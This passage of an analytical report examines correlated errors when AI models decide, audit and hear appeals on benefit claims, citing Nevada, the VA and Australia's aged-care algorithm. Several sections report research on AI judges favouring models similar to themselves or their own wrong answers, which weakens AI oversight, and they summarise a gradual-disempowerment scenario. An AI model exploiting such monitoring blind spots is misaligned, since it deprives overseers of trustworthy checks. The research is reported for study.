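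Whether models appear to share mistakes depends partly on whether the comparison allows for case difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proved that differences in difficulty can make even separately written programs fail together. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of claims. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of claims and both be wrong on 4%. But if three-quarters of the claims are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the rest are hard and each gets 35% right, the models agree on 81.5%. Each is still right on 80% overall. Someone who expected 68% agreement would report a monoculture, although difficulty alone explains the increase.

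Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and HuggingFace results with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. On Helm, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. On HuggingFace, some excess correlation remained, and the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths.

Difficulty is hard to define because the researchers estimate it from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, because a question they all got wrong counted as hard. The OpenAI models' shared mistakes became visible after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered such questions correctly. So the weak correlation on Helm could mean that its models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all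 too similar for the method to detect their shared mistakes.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance what the baseline should explain, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

This is a strong objection to the idea that shared training makes models err together, but it matters less to an agency that wants to know how often its two models will both be wrong. In the example with easy and hard claims, both models are wrong on about 10.8% of all claims instead of 4%, and the people affected lose their money whatever the cause.

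The cause of shared mistakes affects what the agency should do next, as it did with the Medicaid renewal fault. If the claims are hard for every model, the agency would do better to clarify the rule or send such claims to a specialist than to change its supplier. It also needs to measure how often models make the same mistakes on its own claims, because results on general-knowledge questions are a poor guide to how models handle wages that arrive a day early.

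### Training models to fail separately

Someone might try to prevent shared errors while training several models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Their theory covers programs that learn to sort cases into two groups from examples with known answers, a simpler task than a language model's.

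Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on why they fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting point. If most of those choices lead to the right answer for a particular person, an agency can train again on the same data and will probably get a model that is right about her. Cohen and colleagues prove that for learning methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every model fails on her shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

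Retraining does not help if the data lack the information needed to decide her case. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has two wages in a month, and the agency trains on past claims chosen at random.

| Past claims in the training data | Chance that none has two wages in a month |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If the training data has no examples of a certain type of claim, ten models trained on it may all be wrong about the people who make it, however accurate the models are otherwise. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases only more data can reliably reduce the risk. If three models were trained on separate sets of 1,000 claims, all three would lack an example about 5% of the time, as would a single model trained on all 3,000 claims.

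The proof assumes that the answers in the examples are correct. But an agency's staff may have decided past cases wrongly, as in Norway, and a model trained on more of those decisions would only learn the wrong rule more thoroughly.

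## What if AI models also audit the decisions and hear the appeals?

A wrong decision usually has to get past several people before it becomes permanent. An auditor may check the file, an adviser may tell the claimant that the payment looks too low, and an appeal referee may overturn the decision. If AI models take over these jobs too, errors can be correlated across cases, so that one mistake recurs in many files, and across the stages of a single case, so that the decision-maker, auditor, adviser and appeal body all miss the same mistake.

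Suppose again that the claimant with two July wages should get £400. A language model adds up every wage dated in July and pays her £100, which is £300 too little. A second model audits the file, applies the rule the same way and approves the payment. She asks a chatbot whether the agency has made a mistake, and it replies that two wages did arrive in July. If she appeals anyway, another model drafts the referee's ruling, which gives the same reason for leaving the payment at £100.

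### Three checks that each miss one error in five

Extra checks add little when they share a mistake, as they did in the Norwegian fraud cases. If an auditor, an adviser and a referee each miss 20% of wrong decisions, then 0.8% of those decisions get past all three when their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and 20% do when all three miss the same ones.

Even a fairly small shared blind spot can account for most of the errors that get through. Suppose all three miss the same 10% of errors and miss others independently, so that each misses 20% overall. About 10.1% of errors then get past all three, and adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring that below 10%.

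The 0.8% figure also assumes that every error goes through every check. But a claimant may appeal only if her adviser spots the mistake. An error that the auditor missed then survives if either the adviser or the referee misses it, which happens 36% of the time. Even with independent checks, 7.2% of errors get through, nine times the earlier figure. A chatbot that wrongly reassured claimants could therefore do a lot of harm even if the appeal system stayed the same.

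The next table combines the two directions for 10,000 wrong decisions that each go through all three checks. Its second row assumes that a check catches the repeated mistake either in every file or in none.

| Cause of the wrong decisions | Checks miss errors independently | Checks all miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cause for each | About 80 remain | About 2,000 remain |
| One mistake behind all of them | 0.8% chance that all 10,000 remain | 20% chance that all 10,000 remain |

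The expected number of surviving errors is 80 in both rows of the first column and 2,000 in both rows of the second. Correlation across cases changes only the spread, as it did for caseworkers, but correlation across layers makes the expected number 25 times as high.

### How models mark other models' answers

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges had no answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them.

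Resemblance here means how much more often two models agree than they would by chance, given their accuracy. The score is this extra agreement divided by the maximum possible extra agreement. For two equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, it equals the correlation between their errors. The full measure also takes into account which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

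One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

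Kim and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. If a model judges answers by comparing them with its own, it accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models that are better than it is. In the invented agency, an auditing model that added up both July wages would approve the £100 payment and flag caseworker B's correct £400 as an error.

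Asking the auditor to start afresh may not help much. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even though the researchers hid who had written them. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At the low end, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own.

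When the models solved the same questions again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. They did better when asked a narrow question about what the image showed instead of "is this answer correct?" An auditor of the July payment could likewise ask which days' work the second payslip covers, but only if somebody already suspects that the days matter.

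Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that researchers have overestimated models' preference for their own work. When a judge chooses its own wrong answer, the question is often one it finds hard, and it might have chosen any wrong answer. To account for this, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some preference remained, and Jin and colleagues found a clear difference when they also compared models' own errors with other models' errors. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the models and the task.

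Buying the auditor from another company would address favouritism but might do little about hard cases. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%, but the mixed pair still missed more than two errors in five. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

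An agency could also use a panel of AI judges and give less weight to those that tend to fail together. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, reducing the weight of judges that shared failures with one another or with the model under review. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. Reweighting cannot remove a mistake that the whole panel makes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's self-description in a way that human ratings did not. Adding more AI judges would have made that result look more reliable.

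### Where agencies use models in 2026

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) arrange uses of AI in benefit decisions by how much each could affect the result. Turning scanned forms into text is near the low end, and deciding claims without a person is at the high end. In between, a model might summarise documents, check draft decisions for errors or propose a decision for an official to review. They object to rules that treat all these uses as equally dangerous, partly because the existing system is poor. In 2022, nearly half of refusals of American food assistance were wrong or lacked proper notice.

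Nevada has brought a language model into unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a $2.6 million Google tool that reads the documents and evidence from a hearing, checks state law and drafts a ruling. A human referee still conducts the hearing and must approve the draft. The tool takes about five minutes and the referee's review another 10 to 30. A referee working alone needs from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool saves time on complicated appeals but could take longer on simple ones.

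The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents. The agency's director said staff had fixed these problems. But checking rulings against state workers' judgment can't reveal a misreading that the workers share with the tool. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* describes a plan in which the tool also looks up previous appeals, so it could use referees' old mistakes to support new rulings.

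Nevada DETR's own award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports that the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool and had not begun using it on new appeals, so those results can hardly describe ordinary use. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent later that year, reports that the agency has since introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

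An automated tool helps staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs review claims. Employees told Hogan (2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*) that the tool makes mistakes that can lead to delayed or denied benefits. It is unclear whether the tool uses a language model.

| Layer | What a language model could do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Summarise the file or propose a payment | Automated tools in use, not always language models |
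| Audit | Check draft decisions for errors | A proposal by Martin and colleagues |
| Claimant's advice | Explain the decision and the case for an appeal | Hypothetical in the example above |
| Appeal | Summarise the evidence and draft the ruling | In use in Nevada, with a referee's approval |

The claim that passes through models at all four layers is therefore still hypothetical. Nevada's referees are a separate check only as long as they read the evidence themselves. State senator Skip Daly doubts that they will keep doing so: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

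### Officials who hesitate, complain or refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing officials can do harm politically as well as affect accuracy. Citizens influence the state by voting, but the state also has a reason to consider their interests because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. Officials use judgment when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can question or refuse orders.

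A government that can do the same work with software depends less on anyone's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues expect some governments to find this attractive, because AI systems under their control would not challenge them out of personal conviction. People might still review the systems' decisions but may need more AI to understand them.

This is part of a larger argument that similar changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another until people permanently lose control of their future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower point about officials does not depend on that assumption, since the Dutch student-grant office had already replaced officials who used judgment with clerks who typed in forms in the 1980s.

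Recent events give the narrower point some support. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, writes that in July 2026 Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, passed on reports from Veterans Affairs employees that claims technology was producing incorrect information. By November, employees were describing the mistakes to journalists. Outsiders without such contacts may have to go to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for information about an AI-driven programme that decides whether to approve treatment in advance under Medicare, the American health scheme for older people. The group was still obtaining records seven months later, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

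But officials are not a reliable safeguard. David Mason and others objected to income averaging before Robodebt began, and the Australian government went ahead anyway. For years, staff in Norway enforced the wrong rule on benefits abroad. Discretion can also do harm, as it did when Dutch officials gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew.

An official who objects to a policy gives a warning, and if she refuses to process the cases, she also slows the policy down. A model could give the warning too, but it is much less clear why a government would build a model that could obstruct its policy, or whether the public should want such a model.

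### Searching every file and helping people appeal

AI could also make shared errors easier to find. Suppose 100 of an agency's 100,000 claims contain a double wage. A random sample of 300 claims has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. A model could read every file, and even if it recognised the mistake only one time in five, it would flag about 20 of the 100. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other claims, staff would have to find those 20 among roughly 2,000 false alarms. Sorting the flags by payday might help them do this.

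A model that shares the misreading would flag none of the 100 as legal errors. But it could still search for odd results without deciding what the law means. For example, the claimant's payments go from £400 in June to £100 in July and £700 in August, although her wage never changes. That pattern is worth having a person check, however the rule is read.

Cheaper help with appeals would also bring more mistakes to light. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully. If a program decides 10,000 people's cases wrongly and 5% of them appeal, the tribunal receives 500 cases. If delegates draft the appeal letters and 30% appeal, it receives 3,000, and the pattern is much harder to overlook. But a tribunal with six times as many cases has a strong reason to let a model draft its rulings too. If the delegates and the tribunal's model come from similar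 systems, both may miss the same argument.

An agency could also instruct its models to report possible problems, such as a rule with a second plausible reading that would change the payment. This might catch the double wage before anyone lost money, and a model has no career to risk by reporting the same problem thousands of times. But the agency decides who receives the reports and could switch them off if they became inconvenient, whereas the Veterans Affairs employees could take their complaints to Congress and the press.

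## Should an administration keep some disagreement on purpose?

Equal treatment requires an agency to decide like cases alike, and software does this better than any group of caseworkers. But agencies find many of their mistakes when two answers to the same question differ, and a single program gives only one. An agency that keeps some variety in its decisions to expose errors may pay one claimant £400 and her neighbour, who has the same wage and payday, £100. How serious this conflict is depends on whether the disagreement has to affect people's payments.

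### Many employers with one screening test

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. They call a decision arbitrary if the rule behind it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. They argue that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces wrongs nobody, even though she will miss good workers. A rejected candidate would have to show that she owed him a duty to pursue her own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why she would. She would wrong him if the rule hid racial discrimination or broke a promise about how she would choose, but then the wrong would be the discrimination or the broken promise.

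He might complain instead that she treated two equally good workers differently. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only in relation to some purpose. If the purpose is to find good workers, he is again complaining that her rule is bad at finding them.

They think the position changes when every employer buys the same screening software, because the candidate with the wrong shoelaces then can't find work anywhere. Shutting someone out of a whole area of life, such as employment or credit, needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Even a rule that serves employers well may not provide a strong enough justification.

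They propose breaking up the pattern rather than trying to find every arbitrary criterion. Employers could keep several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose one of three models always rejects a good candidate and the other two accept her. If ten firms all use the first model, she gets ten rejections. If each firm picks one of the three at random, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 59,000.

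### A single agency with a legal duty

When a program replaces caseworkers, a benefits claimant can no longer reapply and hope for a different caseworker. A wrong reading of the rule that once depended on who opened her file now reduces her payment every time the same facts recur. She still loses less than a job applicant does when employers share hiring software, because she never had a second agency to try.

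The claim that a single arbitrary decision wrongs nobody applies even less well to a state agency. An employer may choose her own criteria, but an agency must apply those in the statute. Creel and Hellman limit their claim to fields without specific criteria and accept that arbitrariness matters where people have other rights or where the stakes create a duty of accuracy, as in criminal justice. An agency that pays £100 to someone entitled to £400 therefore wrongs her even if it never repeats the mistake.

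Random choice also works badly here. Suppose the agency has two programs that read the rule differently, and it thinks either reading equally likely to be right. In July, 1,000 people have two wages, and one program pays each of them £100 while the other pays £400. If the agency uses one program for everyone, it makes either 1,000 mistakes or none. If it picks a program at random for each person, it makes about 500 mistakes whichever reading is right. The expected number of mistakes is 500 in both cases, but with random choice the agency knows that it is treating hundreds of people unlawfully. It is useful to learn that the two programs disagree, but the agency could have learned that without paying anyone at random.

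### Lotteries for scarce goods

The case for randomness is stronger when a good is scarce. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a fairness-based reason for someone to receive a good. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. A rule that always picks the first patient gives the second no chance of receiving the kidney, although her claim is barely weaker. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give both patients a chance.

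The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would only lose a finger without it and leave another person to die. Jain and colleagues see the same problem in a lottery that gives a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance, so they also propose partial lotteries. For example, an agency with 100 training places and 400 unemployed applicants could give 50 places to the people with the strongest predicted need and draw lots for the other 50 among the next 100.

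One test of the partial lottery used Swiss unemployment records. Without a lottery, about 63% of the people chosen were out of work for at least a year, which was the group the programme was meant to reach. The partial lottery lowered that share by only 0.8%. In one set of simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

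Jain and colleagues do not accept the existing disagreement among officials as a substitute for a fair lottery. Chance may decide whether a claimant gets a strict caseworker, but human bias can still concentrate refusals on the same groups.

This argument does not fit most entitlements well. Broome distinguishes claims, which people have in comparison with one another, from rights, which settle what ought to happen. If the law gives a claimant £400, paying her does not reduce her neighbour's entitlement, so there is nothing to allocate by lottery. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because a court must judge each defendant separately, and the same reasoning applies to a benefit with fixed conditions. They do list welfare benefits as scarce goods, and some are, such as home care with a waiting list. A lottery might fairly decide which of two equally frail people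 gets help first, but not whether either qualifies.

### Deciding some claims twice

An agency can have staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the program's answers. This gives it the disagreement it needs without unequal payments, because the program's payment stands while somebody investigates each difference. If the staff are right, the agency corrects the rule and repays everyone whose claim had the same facts, whether or not it was in the sample.

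The sample has to be fairly large. If an error affects 1 file in 500, the chance that n randomly chosen files include no affected file is 0.998^n. It therefore takes about 1,500 blind decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

This assumes that the person deciding the file recognises the error. The table shows roughly how many blind decisions the agency needs for a 95% chance that someone spots the error.

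| How common the error is | Staff always recognise it | Staff recognise it half the time | Staff recognise it one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 file in 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1 file in 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 file in 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 |

The last two columns also assume that people miss the error independently of one another. A larger sample doesn't help if all the staff share the program's misreading, so the reviewers should include people who work from the statute instead of the agency's manual, such as lawyers from an advice charity.

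A sample of 1,500 files would contain about three with the error. If reviewers make their own mistakes in 2% of files, those three differences will be mixed in with about 30 caused by reviewers, and three may be too few to look like a pattern. The agency could sample more heavily from files with unusual features, but it would have to guess which features matter.

The British estimate for correcting a Universal Credit claim by hand is an hour and a half per file. At that rate, 1,500 decisions would take one person about 16 months. That is a small workload for a large agency, but there is little direct evidence that the method works in benefit offices. The weekly audits of American unemployment claims are similar and find many errors, but the auditors start from a decision the agency has already made.

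### Trying the rule out before launch

If a second team also codes the rule, comparing the two versions can catch slips and contested readings before anyone loses money, but not a misreading that both teams share. The administration has to pay for the second team and for a lawyer to settle the differences.

Staged release can catch problems that testers did not think to check for, such as faulty data or odd combinations of circumstances. The agency can run the new system for a while without acting on its results, or start with a small share of claimants. If a faulty rule would wrong 10,000 people at full launch, starting with 5% of claimants would limit that to about 500. But those 500 would be paid different amounts than other people in the same position. Running the system in the background avoids this, although the agency then has to pay for two processes and wait longer for any improvement.

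A short trial can miss a fault that depends on timing. A June trial of the invented benefit would include no double wages. The Medicaid renewal fault did little visible damage while pandemic rules kept nearly everyone enrolled.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

Australia's system for older people who need help at home is an example of an agency putting consistency first. Since 1 November 2025, a trained assessor has recorded each person's health and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for continuing support at home. The department says the algorithm is a set of rules, not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025).

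The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom of information law, shows that the government had advice to introduce such a system gradually. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed data from a three-month trial in 2023 that covered 22,002 assessments. It advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. The firm did not examine whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

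An error in 1 case out of 500 would have affected about 44 people in that trial. But the trial's main purpose was to collect data for designing the classification, so its size alone does not show that anyone would have noticed it.

Sources disagree about the later testing. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a Senate hearing was told the algorithm was never trialled before launch. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Both could be right, because the Ombudsman found that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

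Outsiders could not have written a second version from the law either. The legal rules set out the first two parts of the calculation, which cover what a person can do and how well existing help meets their needs, but leave out the equations for the third part, which adjusts for complications. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this to reproduce people's results.

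Assessors can override the tool in some cases, although press reports often say they cannot. The department's guidance lets them use the override to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to change continuing support at home, for example by moving someone from level 3 to level 4. Guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust results, although officials later told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove this power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

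The department defends the restriction by arguing that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. This is a serious argument, because aged-care money is limited and a generous assessor could give her clients more than equally frail people get elsewhere. The minister, Sam Rae, also told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

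But the tool can treat people with different needs alike. According to Liao, its results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, and in June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. An assessor who overrode the tool for such a person would not have given her an unfair advantage over someone whose condition was stable.

Overrides can also reveal a shared error. Suppose a fault gives 500 people too little support and assessors override it 30% of the time. At first, 150 people get the right level and 350 do not, which is unfair. But the department then has 150 written reasons that point to the same fault, and can use them to find the other 350 people. The override function already prompts assessors for a reason.

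Without that information, the department depends heavily on people asking for a review within 28 days. It received 989 requests after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June it had finalised 606, upholding 92 decisions and changing or cancelling 132. Most of the other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or cancelled 59% of the 224 decisions that they upheld, changed or cancelled, but people who ask for a review are not typical. The Ombudsman did not establish how often the tool is wrong.

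The department has since let assessors reopen an assessment and change their answers, but not overrule the result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This may help some people, but it is a poor way to find errors. An assessor who thinks a level is too low could learn which answers raise it and enter those, leaving no record of the disagreement.

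On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of 2027.

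In November, a Senate committee also called for a law to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). An opposition bill would allow them. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

An override would probably need little extra staff time, because assessors already see each person. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts their five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion. If assessors mostly raised people's levels, the additional care would cost more than the extra staff time.

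Before parliament decides, the department could find out how often assessors disagree with the algorithm. It could ask them to write down the level they would choose for 1,500 randomly selected people before they see the algorithm's. At ten minutes per person, this would take 250 hours. Nobody's funding would change until the department had looked into the differences.
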